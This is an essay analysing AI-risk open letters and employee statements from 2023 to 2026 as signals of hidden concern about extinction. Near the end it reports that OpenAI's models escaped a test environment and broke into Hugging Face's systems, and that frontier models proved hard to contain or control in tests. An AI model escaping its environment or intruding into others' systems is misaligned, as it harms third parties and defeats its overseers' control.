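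Staff at the Future of Life Institute drafted the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw the text when asked to sign it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The Los Angeles Times noted that executives of the major AI companies did not sign. The letter has since received 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's page.

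In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one signatory had not read the whole text.

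Signatories backed the letter anyway to draw attention to their concerns. They mentioned misinformation, job losses and the power of a few companies far more often than extinction. Some also hoped to make caution easier for others, which is close to what the theory of open letters predicts. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being careful. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, doubted that companies would pause, partly because none trusted the others to do the same.

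These interviews support the objection that signatures overstate agreement. Anyone who sees Vardi's name on the list will naturally assume he supports a pause. If most readers do the same, they will overestimate support for a pause, and the letter will have created a new misperception while correcting an old one. The Future of Life Institute replied that not all signatories agreed with it completely, and that this was fine because nobody could expect full consensus on such hard questions. That reply is reasonable for a petition but less satisfactory for a text meant to tell people what their colleagues think.

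Every signatory who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and the letter was accurate evidence of that belief. However, only about a quarter of the people the students contacted responded, and the weeks of public criticism of the letter before then may have led some to play down how much of it they had endorsed.

### Twenty-two words

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, had the idea for the much shorter statement of May 2023. When he later described its origins to Canadian members of parliament, he said that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. This is some of the most direct testimony for the penalty that the theory assumes, although it comes from the person who initiated the statement.

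When Krueger entered the field, he wanted to hear experts' reasons for not worrying about extinction, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. This part of his account fits the theory of preference falsification less well, because those researchers had no hidden conviction to reveal. They resemble the people in Kuran's later work who never form an opinion because nobody around them voices it. Krueger also said he had seen more researchers become concerned over the years, so at least some of the worry in 2023 was new.

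Hendrycks, whose organization published the one-sentence statement, told Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that in a longer text the core message can get lost and "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would prompt further thought about policies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he compared the discussion he wanted to the one nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

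Roose reported that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun of Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) also signed, as did Russell, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The organizers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, which prevented false signatures like those pranksters had added to the pause letter. LeCun did not sign, and neither did any leader at Meta. Musk and Wozniak, the best-known signers of the pause letter, did not sign either.

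### What each demand costs

Adding claims or demands to a text usually reduces the number of people willing to sign it. If each one independently puts off a tenth of the people who would otherwise sign, 90% of them would sign a text with one claim, 59% a text with five, and 35% a text with ten.

People may sign an open letter even if they object to parts of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that people weigh up such a document and sign if they agree with it on average. A single objection was not enough to stop Vardi from signing. But the heads of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter, probably because of one demand, the pause itself, which would have applied to them. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, then signed a sentence with even less nuance and no call for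 a pause, as Meyer pointed out.

Some people objected to the wording of the 22-word statement, which called for making extinction risk "a global priority". Blake Richards, an AI researcher in Montreal, took this to mean a commitment on the scale of climate policy, with massive government funding and regulation to address the danger. He said he would have supported a sentence that described extinction from AI as something researchers need to consider. That wording might have attracted more researchers, but few newspapers would have put it on the front page.

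The sentence is compatible with very different policies, so readers learn little from it about what the signatories want. In the same month, Altman favored government licenses for the largest models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026), who initiated the sentence, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

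### Attention for present harms

Richards had already criticized both letters in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, with his Montreal colleagues Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie and a Google researcher, Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The three from Montreal explained their position in interviews that September. Their complaint was about priorities, and they did not deny that AI could do grave harm or object to research on extinction. Richards argued that politicians remember only a few points from any meeting and will certainly remember extinction, which then displaces warnings such as not to use biased models in mortgage decisions. Sridhar thought lawmakers would do better to focus on autonomous weapons, where the danger is better understood and easier to act on.

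Other critics made the same charge of distraction more harshly. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that the pause letter drew attention away from the immediate need for regulation and enforcement. The linguist Emily Bender, in a tweet reprinted by the Columbia Journalism Review, compared AI executives to villains who shout about a monster to hide their own practices. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it. Critics accused the pause letter of distraction even though it mentioned propaganda and jobs before losing control of civilization, so a longer text offers little protection against this objection.

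The evidence so far mostly contradicts the critics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, discusses two early studies. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, privacy and other present harms, rose substantially during the rest of 2023. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about the dangers of advanced AI were more supportive of addressing AI's ethical problems. Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments likewise found no loss of concern about present harms. Häggström cautions that much else changed in 2023, so Grunewald's study cannot show that the letters caused the increase.

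Richards was worried about how officials use their limited time, which none of these studies measured. The organizers replied in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* that different dangers often have the same remedies. The center supported the AI Now Institute's proposal to make developers legally liable, which would cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons. This reply is good for liability rules but weaker for policies aimed only at extinction. The environmentalist Bill McKibben might have feared that AI would draw attention away from the climate, but he signed. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time.

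The Montreal researchers also show how little an organizer can infer from a missing name, since they had a different opinion and published it. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, a professional body, released its own letter, whose signatories rejected what Fortune (2023) called a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". That summer it became common knowledge that prominent researchers disagreed. This may have been enough to reassure a researcher who had feared ridicule, since interest in a subject that Turing Award winners argue about in public no longer seems eccentric.

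### Signatures that cost nothing

Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted company leaders, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Häggström makes a similar criticism, writing that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave "at least lip service" to safety by signing and then kept racing.

This objection assumes that signatories risked nothing by admitting to a fear of extinction, whereas the theory of open letters assumes that such an admission had been risky. Each assumption may be right about different people. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a given person is seriously worried. If 80% of worried chief executives would sign, and so would 40% of unworried ones because the warning makes their product seem powerful, a signature raises that chance to only 46%. Among junior researchers, perhaps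 50% of the worried would sign and only 2% of the unworried, who would see no reason to risk their reputation. A signature then raises the chance to about 91%. On these invented but plausible numbers, the signatures of the least famous people on the list are the best evidence of private concern.

The safer organizers make signing, the less a further signature reveals, because people with weak opinions or mixed motives can join at no risk.

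### Publicity for the companies

Several commentators suspected that the warnings were part of a campaign for regulation. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated about a link to executives' requests for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote it. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused large technology companies of lying about some of the risks to bring in strict rules and shut out competitors, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*.

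LeCun agreed with Ng about the danger, but he thought some of the leaders were genuinely worried and mistaken rather than lying. This concession carries weight because he had good reason to make the stronger accusation. His employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, because it released its models for anyone to use and stood to lose from strict rules. A reader who discounts Altman's signature because of his commercial interest should also discount Meta's absence.

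The pause letter makes poor publicity for the leading companies because it asked them to stop. Musk's motives are harder to judge. By July 2023 he had launched xAI, his own competitor to OpenAI, and a late entrant benefits if the leaders wait for six months. This does not make him insincere, since he could have been both frightened and calculating, as could Altman. The companies' later conduct does not settle the question, because they would have kept racing whether their leaders had signed for show or, as Kuipers supposed, each leader was afraid but expected the others to continue.

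Hinton offered himself as a counterexample to Ng. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he wrote that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy.

### Changed minds and removed constraints

Hinton's departure is also the most famous evidence for the revelation account, but it is weaker than it first appears. He did feel constrained, saying that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. But he told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "didn't leave Google just to speak freely". He chose his departure date so that he could talk to the *New York Times* on May 1.

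According to The Irish Times' *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), Hinton never aired grievances about his employer in public, as a matter of principle, and once took a concern privately to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. This constraint also differs from the one in the theory, because a loyal employee does not become free to speak when hundreds of colleagues sign a letter. Hinton had also been speaking out for four weeks when the statement appeared, so the statement could not have freed him to speak. His case shows instead how a famous scientist can help a letter.

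Hinton had not been hiding his opinion for long either. That spring he said, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Bengio changed his mind over the same period and documented the change better. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his opinion. He still distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk and called present harms more tangible. In May he signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, and by October he was writing in a Canadian newspaper that the major risks of AI kept him up at night.

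This person formed an opinion in public over about seven months, which the revelation account does not describe. Nor does this support the usual persuasion account, because neither man credited a letter with changing his mind. Both were reacting to what the new AI systems could do, like Weber's pedestrians putting up umbrellas in the rain. The letters may then have persuaded other people, who had reason to take notice when two founders of the field changed their minds.

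Altman doesn't fit Hendrycks's description of leaders who had voiced their concern only in private. Early in 2023 he had told an interviewer that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Fortune recalled. The statement showed that others shared his concern, but his own view was already public. If it brought hidden worry into the open, it probably did so among less prominent signatories, the researchers and engineers whom no reporter had ever asked. There is no equivalent of Struckman and Kupiec's interviews for these signatories.

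### A right to warn

For employees of AI companies, the obstacle was often contractual. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They named human extinction among the possible consequences of losing control of AI, but their requests were about speech. They asked the companies to:

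- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization
- accept open criticism from staff, as long as they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost departing employees their vested shares if they criticized the company. Such a penalty does not shrink as more people speak out, because a company can enforce a hundred contracts as easily as one. The signatories were trying to reduce this penalty, whereas most open letters are meant to make people expect more support from others.

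Readers could not judge the standing of the six, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell lent the letter their reputations by endorsing it. None of the three worked for the companies concerned, so they could support the request without taking the risk it described.

### From a priority to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Superintelligence Statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures early on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and later reached 134,015. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei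 did not sign.

| Letter | Main request | Signatures | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | More than 350 on the first day | Leaders of Meta, Musk |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Let employees criticize their companies over risks | 13 | Current OpenAI staff under their own names |
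| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The signature totals are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers. Anyone could sign the two Future of Life Institute letters online, so the fourfold increase in signatures from the first to the second could reflect greater public worry, better promotion or both. The Center for AI Safety's list was short because the center sought out experts and public figures.

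Many of the academics who had signed the 2023 warning also signed the Superintelligence Statement, which called for a prohibition, but the three company heads who had signed the warning did not. The statement's core text is 30 words long, only eight more than the 2023 sentence, so length cannot explain their absence. The prohibition can, because it would have stopped their companies. The cheap-signature objection predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the executives sincerely feared extinction and thought, like Dean Ball, that no government could enforce a ban without dangerous powers of its own.

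By then Hinton and Bengio had been warning of catastrophe for more than two years, so the signatures gave new information about policy, not about how worried the two men were. A Republican official who privately favored a ban could see that Bannon had signed, a Democrat could see that Rice had, and each could see that people on the other side had signed too.

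## Statements by employees of AI companies in 2026

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, posted on the forum LessWrong a month before the Superintelligence Statement appeared, Ishual and Bagiński wrote that many employees who had joined AI companies to make AI safer privately thought the race unacceptably dangerous. They urged these employees to say openly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. Speaking out this way was riskier than signing a statement, but employees could keep their jobs while saying that they wanted every company, including their own, to stop.

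Ishual had already made this request to friends in the industry, and condensed many of those conversations into one anonymized dialogue. The friend in the dialogue refuses, expecting to lose colleagues' respect and perhaps the job. Several employees replied to the post and explained why they did or did not speak.

### What employees said in 2025

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to call publicly for a ban. He did not think one was politically achievable, and he expected senior managers who read such calls to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, answered that officials notice when insiders talk about risk but never ask the government to shut down every AI company, including their own. Nanda doubted that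 a few more people speaking out would matter when Hinton was already saying such things. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if anyone could get more than 50 employees, out of thousands, to make that request. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach at the time, but thought that a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

Nanda also told readers not to assume that a silent researcher was hiding something, because the researcher might just disagree. Nanda sincerely doubted that a ban would work, so his refusal to call for one was not preference falsification. But he conceded that he avoided some subjects in interviews, and that listeners who assumed he was saying everything he thought could draw wrong conclusions.

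An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable took a much stronger position, writing that a moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. The employee reported often saying such things at work without much social penalty, and would "probably quit" if large fractions of the staff at rival companies felt the same way, but did not believe that they did. This condition is like a speaking threshold but applies to resigning, since the employee's threshold for speaking was already zero.

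A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, although in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. At one point this person hardly cared about staying at OpenAI but still dreaded doing anything that might get them fired. An open letter should work well against this kind of fear, because it rests mainly on what people imagine about one another. A letter can help less with the Anthropic employee, who was waiting for evidence that rivals would act.

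### *Pacing the Frontier*

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the United States government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

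Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Dean Ball, who by July was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had opposed the proposed ban on superintelligence. He signed this text because he thought it negligent to have no plan for slowing down, whether or not anyone needed one.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He expected readers to learn that many insiders see a possible need for such mechanisms, which is a much weaker claim than that many insiders expect a catastrophe.

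Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from three companies on July 28 by the number of employees that each had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

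The Google figure is probably too high, because some of its signers worked in other parts of Google, such as the cloud business. All the shares also understate support among researchers, since the employee totals include people in sales, recruiting and other jobs who may never have seen the text. Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. Nanda, who also signed, was glad that there was "consensus across labs". The numbers don't establish a consensus, because they show only the minimum level of agreement within each company, and nobody knows how much higher the true level is.

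akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 267 were anonymous, almost a quarter. That is a smaller share than the six out of thirteen who withheld their names from *A Right to Warn*, but those thirteen were criticizing their employers, whereas Anthropic's own chief executive had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The anonymous signers may have joined before they knew that their employers would approve. They may also have feared somebody other than their employer, such as a future one, an immigration officer or strangers online. Whatever the reason, their colleagues learned from those 267 entries that more people agreed, but not whom they could count on.

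The list had grown to roughly 1,400 names by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. About four-fifths of those people had signed by the end of July 28. Under a threshold model, the list would have grown more if thousands of worried employees had been waiting for the first thousand to sign. Perhaps the organizers had already contacted most of those who were willing. Others may have thought they weren't needed, like the students who stayed home in Hong Kong, because the list already had 1,134 names.

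### A modest request and the forecast of fifty

Soares was glad that the statement existed but thought it was still "softpedaling". He found the opening sentence, which says that a better future is possible but not guaranteed, a strange summary of a field whose experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is closer to 2% or 90%. Engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge would close it, he wrote, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also saw little use in "security measures" against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

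Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the organizers many signatures. He thought the statement was close to the strongest one that so many important people would sign. The organizers had separated preparing to slow down from slowing down and had chosen "pacing" over "pause", so people could sign without believing that the time to act had come.

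Soares's criticism of the phrase "emerging risks" is the one that matters most for common knowledge. He suspected that an ordinary reader would think of models that break out of a test environment and hack a company, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. If he is right, the phrase made the statement easier to sign but also made the signatures less informative. Two employees who each meant extinction could see each other's names on the list and still not know that the other meant it too.

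The signatures also do not clearly refute Nanda's forecast, because the request was modest. He had predicted that few employees would ask governments to shut down every company, including their own, but the 2026 signers asked for tools that might one day make a slowdown possible. In 2025 Nanda had called a similarly hypothetical wish "obviously reasonable" and said that even people who opposed a ban could share it. He could therefore sign in July without changing any view he had expressed in September.

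Some signers added personal comments that came closer to the request he had in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity will survive only if it coordinates to slow the race. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. But the website carried only 76 comments, and many of the signers quoted wanted only the option. To refute the forecast, an organizer would have to offer employees a text that asked for a halt and collect more than 50 names.

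The July list is evidence against the broader view that employees would never sign a joint warning about their own industry. But the companies approved of it, and an employee who signs beneath the chief executive takes almost no risk at work, so the list is little evidence of what the same person would do if the chief executive objected. One reader of Mowshowitz's post also argued that employees have the most influence when they press their own management, as OpenAI's staff did when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. In July they were pressing Washington, where they didn't have that leverage.

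### The days after Jacob Coxon resigned

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt locked in a race. He also claimed that senior people voice fear in private and soften it for the press. Of his claims about preference falsification, this one bears most directly on the theory of open letters.

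Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after that post. He confirmed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human values. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote the same night that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

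Zeteo collected statements from nine experts, including Coxon, over 72 hours. The times on four of the replies show how the exchange developed:

| Time after Coxon's post | Employee | Main point | Replying to | Views by September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 23 min | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Coxon | 40.2 million |
| 4 h 38 min | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Unsure about literal extinction, but finds the pace terrifying | Hubinger | 506,000 |
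| 16 h 11 min | Anna Wang, Anthropic | The worry is common among peers there and at Google DeepMind | Coxon | 2 million |
| 21 h 20 min | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | The fear is real and not marketing | Another user | 1 million |

Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team thought the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

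These replies support Coxon's description of what people at the companies believe. They support his claim about softened language less well, partly because he weakened it himself a day later, when he told Axios' *Scoop* that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting a potential for human extinction. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement, so the belief was public. If executives were hiding anything, it was probably how frightened they were, or how soon they expected the danger to arrive.

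### The audience and the price of the signal

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him, and The Next Web later gave a figure of 150 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The number of readers was smaller, because one person can account for several views. But X displays the count beneath each post, so an employee who read Coxon's post could infer that practically everyone she worked with had read it too, much as with the Super Bowl advertisement that Chwe analyzed.

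Coxon also gave up stock to send his message. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and he left after four. Because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, staying silent for two more months could have earned him a lot of money. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone who did not believe in the danger would have had little reason to make that sacrifice, so the sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter that his chief executive had also signed.

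Coxon's departure is imperfect evidence of his sincerity, because he kept his equity in OpenAI and may have had other reasons for leaving a job after four months. A sincere forecast can also be wrong. A commentator at Fortune (2026) admired his sacrifice but thought his posts lacked detail. The commentator suggested that this might help others speak, since they would not feel that they had to prove their case first.

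Drake Thomas's statement shows why it matters whether a speaker actually gives something up. He wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a one-point better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Nobody had offered him that exchange, so he gave up nothing by making the promise. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the share sale brought in billions.

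### How closely the replies fit a cascade

Coxon was well placed to speak first because he had just resigned and no longer had a manager to fear. Hubinger still had one, which probably made his reply more useful to colleagues than Coxon's posts. They could see a team leader say that his employer had no adequate plan, and then watch what happened to him. Wolfe responded to Hubinger rather than Coxon, and took a milder position than either. This is roughly the order to expect if people with weaker convictions have higher thresholds for speaking out.

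However, several of the employees had already spoken publicly. Coxon, Hubinger, Wolfe and Steele appear under their own names on the July 28 copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. In 2025, Soares had cited Hubinger as an example of someone at Anthropic who could call for a stop and keep his job. Turner no longer worked at Google DeepMind, so he didn't risk offending an employer there. Hinton, who told the BBC that week that a 10% risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, had been saying such things for three years. Zeteo thought the employees sounded as if they had been "holding it in", which may be true of some but not of the man who prompted most of the others to speak.

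Employees became much blunter between July and September. In July they signed a letter about AI systems that people might fail to understand or control. In September some of them wrote about the death of all humans and estimated its probability. If the July letter helped, it did so by showing them that their employers would tolerate a mild warning, which made a strong one seem less risky. Wang, Marks and Steele still specified that they were writing in a personal capacity.

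Sharma's resignation is the closest comparison. He left the same company seven months earlier with a warning that the world was in peril, and no chain of colleagues followed him. Granovetter's two crowds differed by one person, and perhaps Sharma lacked someone like Hubinger to respond the same night. But Sharma also left before the July letter and a summer of alarming news, so the two cases can't show which difference mattered.

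Lichtenberg suggests the reaction may have been an availability cascade, a process Kuran described with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim, true or false, more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade would explain how Coxon reached 150 million views when better-known people with the same message had not. The growing anger about data centers, which Lichtenberg also discusses, would explain it too. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and people who already resented the industry had a reason to pass the posts on. Neither explanation applies to employees such as Hubinger, who were already thinking about the danger every day.

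### The summer's news as a rival cause

Employees may also have spoken out because circumstances had changed. In July, about a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models, and the two disclosures came about a week apart, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, and by the time Coxon resigned, it was training a more powerful model.

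Before the breach, Mowshowitz, an informed observer, would have called it premature to make the companies slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and repair severe problems with its models' behavior, and Altman said the company had partly done so. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that recent events had shown a need to spend more on alignment than people had thought. Others mentioned the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had tested models' capabilities for three years, said it still shocked him.

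One commenter in the 2025 debate had predicted something like this. The commenter argued that Washington began to take AI seriously after ChatGPT because officials could try it for themselves, and that this is evidence that groups respond more to demonstrations than to a few brave people. The breach of Hugging Face was a demonstration of that kind. Just as rain leads Weber's pedestrians to open their umbrellas at the same time, the breach could have led a thousand employees to sign the same letter without any of them caring what the others did.

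For the July letter, this explanation is strong but incomplete. Organizers who publish more than a thousand verified or semi-verified names on one day have usually been collecting them for some time, so part of the support probably predates the news. According to Fortune (2026), one of the signers' central concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, combined with misaligned goals. That concern did not depend on a break-in, and Anthropic had already published research on recursive self-improvement in June.

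The timing of the September statements helps to separate the two causes. Employees had known about the breach for about seven weeks, and nothing new about it came out on the evening of September 8. Yet Hubinger replied to Coxon in 83 minutes, and Wolfe replied to Hubinger a little over three hours later. The news may explain why so many of them were frightened that year, but they said so that night because of Coxon's posts. Coxon was not quite the first to speak out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned the day before that the world was unprepared (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Altman had spoken in similar terms within the previous few days.

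Confidential surveys of the same employees in June and late September could have better shown whether their estimates of the danger had changed. Hubinger's public record suggests that his estimate was stable, while Rahtz's surprise suggests that his had risen.

### Warnings before a share offering

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public in 2026, which strengthened the old charge that such warnings are marketing. Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after filing confidentially for its offering. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some repeated the accusation in September, adding that the two companies wanted rules only dominant firms could live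 with.

The accusation fits the June post better than the September replies. Hubinger told potential investors that his company was not clearly on track to solve its most important technical problem, a statement unlikely to help sell stock. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, responded by demanding a pause in the offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anthropic kept quiet at first, but its spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had always been open about both the benefits and the unprecedented risks of AI, and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

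Still, employees who held equity had a financial stake in how powerful the technology seemed to investors, whether or not they thought about it when they posted. Marks wrote that developers continue despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. The anonymous Anthropic employee had described the second motive a year earlier. Both would prefer that everyone stop but don't trust the others to do so.

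Other skeptics doubted the danger rather than the motives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop". He was not a neutral judge, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who worries about cyberattacks and disinformation, knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. The computer scientist Cal Newport called OpenAI's experiments reckless but considered fears of superintelligence unfounded. Marcus and Newport had no evident stake in the offerings, and their objections did not depend on whether Anthropic's employees were sincere.

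### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, as Anthropic was about to go public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic had in fact weakened its pledges that February by abandoning a unilateral commitment in its safety policy, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* had recounted.

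The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people who agree on little else. Soares signed, as did Marcus, who sees no realistic path to extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder who campaigns for faster AI development. Other signers included Dietterich, who criticized AI Impacts' survey; Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; and Pinker, whose account of common knowledge fits what the organizers were doing. The signers made public their shared distrust of one company, so the list is not a count of people who fear extinction.

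None of the names displayed on the statement's website belongs to a current employee of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Over 500 people at Anthropic had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when their chief executive did, so the difference could reflect fear of the employer or, equally, honest disagreement. Hubinger, for example, is as worried as most of the signatories and has said that Anthropic is trying its best.

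Six days later Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

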